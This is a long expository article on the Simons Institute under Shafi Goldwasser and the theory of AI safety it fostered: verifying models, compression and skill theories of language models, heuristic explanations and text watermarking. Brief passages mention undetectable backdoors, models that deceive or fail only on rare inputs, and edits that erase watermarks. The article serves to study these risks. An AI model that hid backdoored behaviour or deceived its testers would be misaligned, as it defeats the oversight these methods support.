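# Shafi Goldwasser at the Simons Institute: how its programs brought theoretical computer scientists to AI safety

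## How the Simons Institute works, and its first years under Goldwasser, 2018–2022

The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, for theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot do efficiently. It has only a handful of permanent scientists; most of its researchers are visitors who come for a semester or a summer to study one subject together. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer, directed it from January 2018 to August 2024. Late in her directorship and just after it, the institute ran a series of events on large language models and their safety. In 2026, Goldwasser co-founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit for AI safety research.

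The Simons Foundation, a New York charity that funds science, gave Berkeley $60 million over ten years for the institute. It opened in July 2012 under Richard Karp, a Berkeley computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Karp wanted theorists to look at biology, physics and economics as well as their own problems. He said in SIAM News' *Berkeley Tops Competition for Simons Institute in Theoretical CS* (2012) that "nature seems to be computing in some sense". The four big questions that Berkeley named for the new institute concerned database privacy, evolution, the regulation of immunity and cancer, and climate models.

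Karp stepped down at the end of 2017, and Goldwasser succeeded him after a worldwide search. She had shared the 2012 Turing Award with Silvio Micali for work that put cryptography on a mathematical footing. Her inventions include encryption that provably leaks nothing useful about a message, and zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. She also helped to create interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a more powerful, untrusted prover and has only a small probability of accepting a false claim.

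In the foundation's announcement, *Shafi Goldwasser Appointed Director of the Simons Institute*, Goldwasser compared the role of algorithms in modern society to that of the laws of nature in the physical world. She promised to continue the search for the fundamentals of computation and for "findings that enable technological progress and positive social change". She did not mention AI there, but machine learning was already among the institute's listed subjects, and Peter Bartlett, who specializes in its mathematical theory, had become associate director six months before her term began.

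### How a program comes about

A program at the institute is a research stay of a summer or a semester for a group of visitors, and it includes workshops. Researchers in the field propose the programs. In April 2026, Sampath Kannan, then the associate director, asked the worldwide community for proposals by 15 June for programs in autumn 2027 or later (*Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing is accepting new proposals*, 2026). He encouraged proposers to contact the leadership before the deadline for a first reaction to their topic. The Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of senior researchers, reviews the proposals, and the institute sets its calendar up to about two years ahead.

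The chosen organisers then gather participants, typically 60 to 70 long-term visitors. Some are early-career research fellows. Others are established scientists, since the Simons Institute (2025) requires its long-term visitors to be active researchers past their postdoctoral years. A program often opens with a "boot camp", several days of tutorials that give everyone a common vocabulary. Workshops follow, each bringing in people for a few days. Two programs usually run at the same time.

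A director therefore does not choose the subjects alone. She can encourage a group to apply, tell it early whether an idea looks promising, and lend the institute's name and rooms to shorter events. The lag also makes it harder to credit Goldwasser with particular early programs, because most of the 2018 calendar, and probably much of the 2019 one, must have been in place when she arrived.

### Machine learning, language models and alignment

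In machine learning, a computer program adjusts a large set of numbers, its parameters, until its outputs fit a collection of examples. In 2018 the standard case was a classifier, which takes an input such as an image or a medical record and returns a label. Most of the strongest classifiers were neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of simple arithmetic.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a probability for each possible next token based on the tokens so far, then software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. For each token, each layer of a transformer computes how much weight to give the other available tokens, then mixes in information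 from them according to those weights. This lets the model connect a pronoun to a name on the previous page.

Learning to predict text does not by itself make a model helpful or safe, because a model trained on the web can continue a fraudster's letter as easily as a recipe. Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend and value. It is one part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and the loss of human control.

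### Goldwasser's case for cryptography in machine learning

Goldwasser made her argument about AI years before the institute held events on language models. She set it out most fully in a 2018 lecture to cryptographers, *Cryptography & Machine Learning*, where she named "Cryptography for Safe Machine Learning" as their field's next frontier.

Goldwasser began with the history of cryptography and machine learning. For decades, each field had drawn results from problems the other could not solve, or as she put it, "Bliss for Crypto is a Nightmare for ML". Suppose the examples given to a learning program are messages encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher, and the label on each is the last bit of the hidden message. A program that learned to predict the labels would be reading part of the message. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in the 1980s that, if RSA is secure, some quite simple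 functions are therefore impossible to learn efficiently. Cryptographers also based new encryption schemes on learning problems that nobody could solve, in which one must recover a secret from equations with small errors in them.

By 2018 Goldwasser thought cryptography and machine learning should have the same goal. Learned models were helping to decide who got a loan or bail and which neighbourhoods the police patrolled, and power was moving to whoever held the data. Cryptographers had spent more than thirty years on methods for keeping a computation private and correct when some of the participants cheat. In 2018 she listed eight problems for them to work on, but her 2020 invited talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS had just the three headings in its title, *Robustness, Verification, Privacy*.

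A hospital may want a diagnosis from a company's model without showing the company its patient records, while the company may not want to hand over the model. Homomorphic encryption lets the company compute on the records without decrypting them, but this takes a lot of computing time. Garbled circuits, an older technique in which the two sides jointly evaluate a scrambled version of the program, are faster but require sending far more data. Goldwasser described Gazelle, a 2018 system that uses homomorphic encryption for the linear layers of a neural network and garbled circuits for the rest.

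Training is harder, because it passes over all the data many times and the data often belong to several institutions. Even a perfectly secret training run leaves a gap, since the finished model can reveal the records behind it. Differential privacy addresses this. A training algorithm A has the property if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set T of possible results,

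P[A(S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ T] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, nobody can tell much from the model about whether the data included a given person's record. But Goldwasser noted that private learning can need many more examples.

**Verification of models.** People who buy a model or are subject to its decisions should be able to check that it is as good as its maker says, and that nobody has poisoned the training data or altered the result. The next part of this section covers this topic in detail, because Goldwasser and three colleagues proved theorems about it.

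Small, deliberate changes to an input, such as an image, can make a classifier mislabel it, which is dangerous in a self-driving car or a virus scanner. Goldwasser said in 2018 that cryptographers were not yet contributing to research on defending against this. She hoped for a model that an attacker could fool only by solving a problem as hard as breaking a cipher, which she called her "Holy Grail", but there was no construction for one. In 2022 she and her co-authors proved a related, discouraging result, that backdoors in models can be undetectable.

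Goldwasser's list of problems changed slightly between talks. In *The Emerging Role of Cryptography in Trustworthy AI*, which she gave at a conference on machine learning systems in 2020, the third problem was tracing modified models. In a 2021 talk with the same title, at a women-in-data-science event, she replaced tracing with robustness. She had already discussed tracing in the 2018 lecture, where she described watermarking a neural network by training it to give prearranged wrong answers on a few planted inputs, so that its owner could later recognise a stolen copy. Watermarks later came up again at the institute, this time as hidden signals in generated text.

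In all these talks the adversary is a person or a company, such as a thief, a data poisoner, or a vendor who exaggerates. In much of the later work on AI safety, the concern is that the model itself may deceive. The mathematics of interactive proofs carries over to that case because it does not depend on who the prover is.

### Checking a model with less data than it takes to train one

In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (2026), slides for a March event at MIT, Jonathan Shafer imagined a customer who tries out a seller's AI model and finds it 80% accurate. The customer needs only a few hundred fresh test cases to measure that figure, but this doesn't establish whether 80% is good. The data may be so noisy that no model could do better, or the seller may have done a poor job and a competent rival would have reached 95%.

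Shafer had helped make this problem precise in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020), a four-author paper that defined PAC verification. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", Valiant's 1984 standard for successful learning.

The definition starts from an unknown distribution of examples x, each with a label y that is 0 or 1. A hypothesis h is a rule that predicts the label, and its error L(h) is the probability that it gets a random example wrong. Fix a class H of allowed rules, and write L(H) for the lowest error that rules in the class can reach. The prover, who has done the learning, proposes an h. The verifier draws some examples of its own, exchanges messages with the prover, and then either outputs a hypothesis or rejects. It is looking for

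L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

If the prover is honest, the verifier must end up with such a hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ. If the prover is dishonest, even with unlimited computing power, the verifier must either reject or output such a hypothesis with the same probability. If ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.01, a dishonest prover has at most a 1% chance of getting the verifier to accept a hypothesis whose error rate is more than two percentage points above the best one's.

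If some rule in the class is known to be perfect, the verifier only has to test the proposed rule on roughly 1/ε² examples, however complicated the class. Learning takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, where d, the VC dimension, measures how rich the class is and can be arbitrarily large. In practice, a perfect rule isn't known to exist, so the verifier must also judge L(H), which depends on every rule in the class, including those nobody has proposed.

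Goldwasser and colleagues get round this with what they call a certificate of loss. Suppose each rule in a class calls a patient ill if their blood test score is above some cut-off. The prover points to two groups, ill patients who score below a certain value and healthy patients who score above it, each making up 7.5% of the population. Any cut-off low enough to catch someone in the first group misjudges everyone in the second, so every cut-off misjudges at least one whole group and is wrong on at least 7.5% of patients. The cut-off at the dividing value is wrong on both groups, 15% in all, so the verifier knows that its error is at most twice the best achievable. To check this, the verifier needs only enough samples to confirm the sizes of the two groups.

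This saves little for a rule with a single cut-off, but more for a class of rules that combine d cut-offs. Learning such a rule takes a number of examples proportional to d, while the verifier needs only about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The prover sends d certificates, in effect a table of how often each kind of error occurs, and the verifier tests whether the table fits the data. Testing a finished table takes far fewer examples than compiling one. If the table has 10,000 entries, a learner needs on the order of 10,000 draws to compile it. But among a few hundred draws, some will already land on the same entry twice, and the verifier can detect a false table from the pattern of these repeats.

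This result guarantees only an error of up to 2·L(H) + ε, instead of L(H) + ε. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the looser target does not explain the whole saving, because learning to that target still takes about d examples, and so does estimating the best achievable error without a prover's help.

They also found a different way for a prover to help, which works for a broad class of functions that includes decision trees. No one knows how to learn these functions efficiently from random examples alone; the known efficient methods choose inputs and ask for their labels. In the protocol, the verifier has only random examples, so it asks the prover to make the queries, and arranges them so that it already knows the answers to a random few. A prover who lies risks being caught on one of those. The proof covers only inputs drawn uniformly at random. For another class of functions, they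 proved that the verifier needs roughly as many examples as a learner would.

The usual cryptographic proof shows only that a remote computer ran a program correctly, so a company could train a network exactly as promised on skewed data and deliver a bad model with a valid proof. PAC verification instead tests the model's average error on one distribution. A model could pass and still fail on rare or hostile inputs, and cut-off rules are much simpler than neural networks.

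In the NeurIPS talk, Goldwasser used a political example to present the work, according to Saurabh B's notes, *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021). California's voters had just rejected Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with statistical risk assessment, and some opponents of cash bail also distrusted the algorithms. The notes list neural networks, fairness and safety as future work. Other researchers have since extended the theory. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) supplies general tools for building such protocols, and *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) cites the original paper.

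### The programs on machine learning

While Goldwasser was giving these talks, the institute's programs were approaching machine learning from several sides.

Data privacy came first, in spring 2019, with the program "Foundations and Applications of Data Privacy". Kobbi Nissim, one of the inventors of differential privacy, was among its organisers. The Harvard Privacy Tools Project, in *PI Kobbi Nissim Co-Organizes Semester-Long Program*, listed computer science, statistics, law and social science among the disciplines taking part, and described an agenda that ran from theorems to policy. The topic matched the first of Goldwasser's three headings almost exactly, but given the timing she probably did not choose it, and database privacy had been on Berkeley's list since 2012.

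A program on deep learning, the study of many-layered neural networks, followed that summer. Its boot camp ran from 28 to 31 May 2019. Carron's *Saturday Morning Videos Deep Learning* (2019) lists the lectures, which show what puzzled theorists at the time. Bartlett and Alexander Rakhlin of MIT gave four lectures on generalization, the question of why a network that has fitted its training examples also does well on new ones. Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, gave one session of the four-day camp on adversarial examples, the hostile inputs under Goldwasser's third heading.

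A week later the institute and the Sloan Foundation sponsored a three-day workshop on racial bias in data, *Wrong at the Root* (2019). The organisers' premise was that training can average out random noise, but systematic bias in the data passes into the model. Goldwasser had made a similar point for a general audience on the podcast Future Hindsight (2018), where she also warned that people who know which algorithm is in use can feed it doctored data.

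"Theory of Reinforcement Learning" ran from 19 August to 18 December 2020. Its organisers were Csaba Szepesvári, Emma Brunskill, Bubeck, Alan Malek, Sean Meyn, Ambuj Tewari and Mengdi Wang. The University of Florida's *Simons Institute Fall program on Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as "Two years in the making!", which puts the start of planning in Goldwasser's first year. In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. AI companies later used this method to train language models on human ratings of the models' answers. A recurring problem in alignment is that a system can earn a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

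Researchers discussed that problem explicitly at the institute in the summer of 2022, during a six-week cluster (the institute's name for a smaller summer program) on AI and Humanity. The organisers were Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Jake Goldenfein, Helen Nissenbaum, Connal Parsley and Qian Yang. Gilbert was an alumnus of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley's AI safety group. CHAI's *Simons Institute, AI and Humanity Workshop at UC Berkeley* (2022) reported on the public workshop of 13 to 15 July. The cluster's seminars covered recommender systems that optimise for engagement at the expense of values, and the practice of putting a "human in the loop" so that somebody is liable when a machine errs.

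Few of the participants would have called this AI safety. In *Who is the 'human' in human-centred AI?*, Phan, O'Neill and Sokol (2022), three visitors from Australia, thought the phrase "human-centred AI" hid a contradiction: designers use machines because people are fallible, then rely on people to catch the machines' mistakes. The cluster included scholars from law, philosophy, media history and design as well as computing, and the three visitors found translating between disciplines among the hardest parts of the six weeks. Their list of topics also included language technology as a possible way to intervene in toxic conversations.

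## The 2023 workshop on large language models and transformers

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 (Douglas, *Large Language Models*, 2023). By April, complexity theorists were discussing it, and one had tried to model a language model mathematically in an informal lecture. The institute sets its semester programs up to two years ahead, which was too slow for this subject, but it can organize a workshop much sooner. "Large Language Models and Transformers" ran from 14 to 18 August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release.

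Umesh Vazirani, a Berkeley theorist known for his work on quantum computing, organized the workshop. Bob Carpenter, who gave a short talk on the last day, thanked him for "organizing and running it so calmly" in *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley*. Scott Aaronson, a former student of Vazirani's who was on leave at OpenAI, also named him as the host in *Palate cleanser*. Goldwasser appears on the schedule once, as moderator of a 45-minute panel on the Wednesday morning, after a talk on copyright by Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley. As director, she may have done much that the schedule doesn't list.

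The workshop had 24 full talks, a second panel and an afternoon of short talks. Yin Tat Lee of Microsoft Research opened the week with a talk on what GPT-4 could do, and speakers from Google DeepMind and Hugging Face covered how models improve with size and data. Some of the theorists had begun running experiments. Gregory Valiant of Stanford described tests of how well transformers learn a new function from examples in the prompt (*In-Context Learning*, 2023). Dan Klein, a Berkeley specialist in language processing, asked in *Are LLMs the Beginning or End of NLP?* what was left for his field, and warned that a model can be general, fragile and dangerous at the same time. The other speakers included cognitive scientists and a roboticist.

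Only a minority of the talks were about safety. Aaronson spoke about watermarking generated text, and Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind spoke about whether aligned models withstand hostile inputs. But the talks by Ilya Sutskever, Sanjeev Arora and Paul Christiano gave theorists much to debate, as each speaker proposed a way to reason mathematically about systems that nobody had designed line by line.

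### Sutskever on prediction as compression

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew the week's only standing-room crowd, according to Carpenter. He told the audience he could not discuss much of the company's technical work. He had recently moved all his own research to alignment but had no results ready to show, so he went back to ideas from 2016. *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* includes a machine transcript of the talk.

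Sutskever began with supervised learning, where every training example comes with the right answer. Theory guarantees that if a model has fewer degrees of freedom than there are training examples, and does well on them, it will also do well on new examples from the same source. Language models get most of their training without supplied answers. They learn to predict text, and people then use them to translate or answer questions. Sutskever said he had never seen a satisfying mathematical account of why getting better at predicting text should help with these other tasks.

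His own account starts from an old equivalence between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next word probability p, a compression program can store that word in about log₂(1/p) bits. A word with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Better predictions therefore make a smaller file, and the total number of bits needed to store a text is the quantity that training is meant to reduce.

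Now take two files, X and Y, and write C(X) for the compressed size of X. A good compressor that gets both files at once should do at least as well as it does on each alone:

C(X and Y together) ≤ C(X) + C(Y).

Any saving from compressing the files together comes from patterns they share. Suppose X, a large collection of French text, compresses to 900 megabytes, and Y, a small file of French sentences with English translations, compresses to 10. If they compress to 904 megabytes together, X already implied 6 of Y's 10 megabytes, and a model trained on X has a head start on translation.

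The perfect compressor would find the shortest program that prints the file. That program's length is the file's Kolmogorov complexity. No other compressor can beat it by more than a fixed amount, because the other compressor's output, bundled with its decompressor, is also a program that prints the file. Sutskever described a learner this good as having no "regret", since no other learner could have got more help with Y from X. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, but he suggested that training a large neural network is a rough search through possible programs, and that bigger networks come closer to the ideal.

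He used images as evidence, because one can explain a text model's behaviour without mentioning compression. In 2020 OpenAI had trained a transformer to predict pictures pixel by pixel. The better it predicted, the more useful its internal features became for recognising objects. The method reached 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, but fell short of the best methods of the time on the harder ImageNet set.

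*Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* reports a listener's objection that the order of the data affects the training of a network but not Kolmogorov complexity. Pseudorandom generators pose a worse problem, which cryptographers would spot at once. A generator stretches a short key into a long string that no efficient test can tell from noise. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, since the key and the generator's code are enough to print it, yet no practical learner could find the pattern. Goldwasser had made much the same point in 2018 about learning from encrypted messages.

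Recent work has tried to bring limits on computing power back into the theory. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a measure of the structure that an observer with bounded computing power can learn from data. The measure counts pseudorandom output as noise and is meant to account for the effect of the data's order too. An October survey, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), says the classical notion is "not by itself an adequate foundation for computational learning" and calls for a theory of descriptions that run in limited time and how hard those descriptions are to find. Compression can also go too far. *Know Your Limits* (2025) proves that a model generalises worse if training pushes its loss below the entropy of the training data, meaning the part that is inherently unpredictable.

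Other work has built on the idea more directly. *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws* (2025), for example, treats the training of language models as an approximation to joint Kolmogorov complexity. The compression account plausibly explains why learning to predict text helps with other tasks, but it gives no estimate of how much it helps. Sutskever later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*).

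### Arora on how skills combine

Arora, a theorist at Princeton, wanted to explain why larger models acquire many abilities at about the same time, and why they can combine them. He had just published the theory with Anirudh Goyal of Google DeepMind (*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, 2023). It doesn't analyse training at all. It takes as given the scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments that predict a model's loss from its size and its data. For one family of models with N parameters and D training tokens, the law is

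loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The constant is the entropy of language, the uncertainty that remains because a writer could have chosen other words. The other two terms are the excess entropy, which comes from the model's shortcomings. Multiplying both N and D by ten roughly halves the excess but barely changes the total loss, which is why a small drop in loss can come with a large change in behaviour.

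Arora and Goyal illustrate this with a famous test sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers know that "they" means the councilmen, so a model that gives each reading a 50% chance incurs one bit of excess entropy. The loss from such errors is all excess entropy, so the model must make fewer of them as the excess falls. The theory assumes that multiple-choice questions like "Who feared violence?" can test understanding of any piece of text, and that the model's loss on them closely tracks its excess entropy.

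The next step in the argument is a graph in which lines join each piece of text to the skills it requires, a small set chosen at random. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on the pieces joined to that skill. Suppose each piece requires 16 skills and the model fails on 10% of pieces. For a fifth of the skills to have error rates above 25%, more than half of the lines from the failed pieces would have to lead to that fifth. By the theorem, a large random graph almost certainly has no set of 10% of the pieces with lines this concentrated, so the result holds whichever pieces the model fails on. At least 80% of the skills therefore have error rates of 25% or less.

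Combinations of skills can be handled by joining the pieces in pairs. If the model's error rate on single pieces has halved, its chance of making an error anywhere in a pair is no higher than its previous chance of making one on a single piece. Each pair of pieces contains random pairs of skills, so the same argument works with pairs of skills in place of single ones. A tenfold increase in scale therefore makes a model at least as good at most pairs of skills as it was at single skills, and further tenfold increases extend this to groups of four and then eight.

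The combinations of skills a model can handle soon outnumber those its training data could contain. If a model handles each of 10,000 skills well after training on 10 billion tokens, the theory predicts that it will handle most groups of eight after training on 10 trillion. There are more than 10²⁷ such groups, even ignoring order. Even if every token had illustrated a different group, the training text would have covered fewer than one in 100 trillion of them. Arora and Goyal present this as evidence against the "stochastic parrot" view, in which a language model only recombines what it has read. If they are right, safety researchers cannot rule out a behaviour just by checking that it is missing from the training data.

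Early in Arora's talk, the audience pressed him to say what a skill is. He had no definition, which Carpenter says drove them "into a frenzy of interruptions". The theory doesn't require a list of skills, but it assumes that they mix at random. This may not be true of real text, since a poem and a tax form require very different sets of skills. The theory's guarantee also covers only text like the training data, and it allows for some skills that the model never learns.

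Later researchers have tried to make skills concrete. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) organises them into a taxonomy and uses it to generate training data, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studies the order in which models learn. Both cite Arora and Goyal. A taxonomy partly answers the audience's complaint, but doesn't show that skills mix at random in ordinary text.

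### Christiano on explanations that fall short of proof

Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, presented more questions than results. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks usually want an informal understanding of how a model works, which is hard to check. A formal proof would settle the matter, but nobody knows how to produce one for a large model. In *Formalizing Explanations of Neural Network Behaviors* (2023), he proposed a kind of explanation "much weaker than proving" that might still make AI safer.

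He had laid out the mathematics the year before. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from the way mathematicians guess at things they can't prove. Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. Nobody can calculate the exact chance that x and x + 2 are both prime, so assume for now that the two events are independent and multiply:

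1/ln N × 1/ln N = 1/(ln N)².

That gives about N/(ln N)² twin pairs below N, which grows without limit. The estimate needs adjusting because if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning fails badly for x and x + 1, since one of them is always even. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument is always open to revision, because someone may notice a connection that changes the answer.

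A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and outputs "true", "false" or "don't know". Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that takes a statement and any number of heuristic arguments, and always outputs its best estimate of the probability that the statement is true. New arguments can change the estimate, but repeated or irrelevant ones should not. They listed six properties the program should have, and knew of no program that had all six.

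ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the use for safety with a model that does something catastrophic only when three conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Testers who ran the model on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one failure. If they understood the model well enough to know that the conditions were independent, they could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results. ARC would like to train models to lower such estimates, so that a model could not pass just by behaving well on every input its makers tried.

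David Matolcsi worked on this at ARC and left in January 2025 "very skeptical". His main worry, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that some facts about a model have no explanation inside it. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" only because its training text did. But if an explanation may accept that as a brute fact, it might also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked", which is what needs explaining. ARC replied in 2026, in the comments on his post, that the second fact is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would not accept it without explanation. The principle is reasonable, but ARC has yet to show that it works on a model trained on real data.

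ARC has made progress on a much simpler problem. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate the average output of a basic type of neural network with random weights, without running the network. The method follows an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer. With four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of testing on random inputs with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, and it did even better on rare events. But the method depends on the weights being random. Training adds structure to them, and someone would have to specify which parts of that structure the method should follow.

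Aaronson has also worked on the underlying theory. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) studies random networks as a test case for ARC's conjecture that surprising regularities in a computation always have an explanation. Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that good explanations very likely exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is practical at below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

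### What participants took away

Carpenter thought Samuelson's copyright talk was the highlight, and admired how she handled a crowd that interrupted more than any he had seen. He urged everyone to watch Steven Piantadosi, a Berkeley cognitive scientist, argue that ChatGPT is more than a stochastic parrot. He found Sutskever's refusal to discuss language models "adversarial". After several talks that tested GPT-4 from the outside, he concluded that the field needed much better ways of evaluating models. He also described a neat result from the short talks by Nayoung Lee, a doctoral student at Wisconsin, who had found that transformers learn arithmetic very well if they write the answer's digits in reverse.

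Aaronson called the workshop "excellent" and went straight from it to Crypto 2023, a cryptography conference in Santa Barbara, where he gave a plenary lecture on "Neurocryptography", or what cryptography can contribute to AI safety. Goldwasser had argued to cryptographers five years earlier that their field could contribute. Aaronson described himself as neither a cryptographer nor an AI person.

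## The 2024 workshop on alignment, trust, watermarking and copyright

Goldwasser's directorship ended in August 2024, just before the institute began a special year on large language models and transformers. The autumn part included a workshop on alignment, trust, watermarking and copyright. The institute ran the spring part with IVADO, an AI research consortium in Montreal. IVADO's *Large Language Models and Transformers* lists Goldwasser among the eight spring organisers, along with Vazirani, who had run the 2023 workshop, and Boaz Barak, a Harvard theorist who has worked on watermarks and copyright. The institute plans up to two years ahead, so Goldwasser was probably still director during much of the preparation for the special year.

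*#AcademicRunPlaylist* (Academic Run Playlist, 2024), a listener's notes on recorded lectures from the end of October, includes four talks at the institute that fit the workshop's title. Aloni Cohen spoke about differential privacy and copyright, Taylor Sorensen about aligning models with people whose values differ, Shafer about undetectable backdoors, and Raluca Ada Popa about private document retrieval for language models.

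### Watermarks that leave the probabilities alone

A teacher can check whether a model wrote an essay by running a program trained to distinguish human from machine writing, but such programs make mistakes. Aaronson said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that people had caught them classifying parts of Shakespeare and the Bible as machine-written. He expected them to become less accurate as language models got better at imitating human writing. The company behind the model could instead store all its output and search the archive on request, but the results might reveal how other customers had used the model.

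A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that the company adds while the model generates text. Anyone with the secret key can detect it later. *Watermarking for Generative Models* (Mantri and Wang, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, begins with a simple version that randomly splits the vocabulary into red and green tokens and makes the green ones more likely. The detector counts green tokens. Favoring green tokens makes the writing worse, and the detector can flag a human author whose subject happens to need many of them.

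In autumn 2022, while at OpenAI, Aaronson found a way to add a watermark without changing the model's probabilities. Normally, software draws each token i at random with the probability p_i that the model gave it. In Aaronson's scheme, a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, takes the last few tokens together with each candidate i and returns a number r_i between 0 and 1. The software picks the token with the largest value of

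r_i^(1/p_i).

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the function gives them 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2. The three values are 0.6² = 0.36, 0.9^3.33 ≈ 0.70 and 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003, so the second token is chosen, although the first was more probable.

Over many draws, each token is still chosen exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify. If r_i is uniformly random, r_i^(1/p_i) falls below a value t with probability t^p_i, so its density at t is p_i·t^(p_i − 1). The values for all the other tokens fall below t with probability t^(1 − p_i), because those tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p_i. Multiplying the density by this probability gives p_i for every t between 0 and 1, so token i is chosen with probability p_i.

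The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model. It recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up the scores −ln(1 − r). In ordinary text r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average score is 1. Watermarked text has a higher average because winning tokens tend to have r close to 1. The token that won in the example scores −ln(1 − 0.9) ≈ 2.3.

How much text the detector needs depends on how much choice the model had. If δ is the average entropy per token and α the acceptable chance of error, Aaronson proved that the number of tokens grows like

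(1/δ²) · log(1/α).

Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the text required, while cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it. A list of the first 200 prime numbers has almost no entropy, so it can hardly be watermarked. Aaronson reported in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that a few hundred tokens of more ordinary text seemed to be enough for OpenAI's prototype.

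The scheme's reliance on the "last few tokens" is a weakness. Aaronson was using groups of five, so changing one word spoils up to five scores. Changing every tenth word leaves about half the scores intact, but changing every fifth word can destroy them all. Shorter groups would survive more editing, but they recur more often, and each time a group recurs the function returns the same numbers. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, found prompts, such as a request for a list of 20 movies, where the resulting bias was obvious.

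They removed the dependence on previous words. In their scheme, the company and the detector share a long list of random numbers, and each response uses a stretch of the list from a random starting point. The detector slides the text along the list to find a good match, allowing for missing and extra words. For text from OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, the detector could reliably recognise 35 tokens even after random edits to 40–50% of them. It also recognised 50-token passages that had been translated into French or Russian and back. Detection was much weaker for Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, because its answers are more predictable. Only about a quarter of its responses, typically around 100 tokens long, were detectable.

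Kuditipudi and colleagues call their watermark distortion-free because any single response has the same distribution as it would without the watermark. The guarantee does not cover several responses taken together. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, give an extreme example in which a model is supposed to output random strings of bits, but the watermarked version picks one random string as its key and returns it every time. Each response is random on its own. The scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues is less extreme, but a list of 10,000 numbers allows at most 10,000 different answers to a prompt, and a user should expect a repeat after about 100. A longer list delays repeats but slows detection. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, describe a more recent scheme designed to avoid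 both problems.

### Undetectability

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, asked for a guarantee that covers any number of responses. Or Zamir had been one of Goldwasser's co-authors on undetectable backdoors the year before, and the new definition has the same cryptographic form. Let D be any efficient program that sends prompts to a model, chooses each one in light of the earlier answers, and finally outputs 1 if it thinks there is a watermark. The watermark is undetectable if, for every such D,

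|P(D outputs 1 on the original model) − P(D outputs 1 on the watermarked model)| ≤ negl(λ).

Here λ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. D can also query the original model. An undetectable watermark cannot noticeably lower the quality of the text by any measure that a computer can calculate efficiently, since D could use that measure to tell the two models apart.

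A good detector must also be sound and complete. Soundness means that text written without knowledge of the key has only a negligible chance of being flagged. Christ and colleagues considered false accusations completely unacceptable, and noted that existing detectors wrongly flagged non-native writers of English more often. Completeness means that the detector finds the watermark when the response contains enough randomness. This condition is needed because no undetectable scheme can mark a response that the model was certain to give. Christ and colleagues measure the randomness by the response's empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model would give exactly that response.

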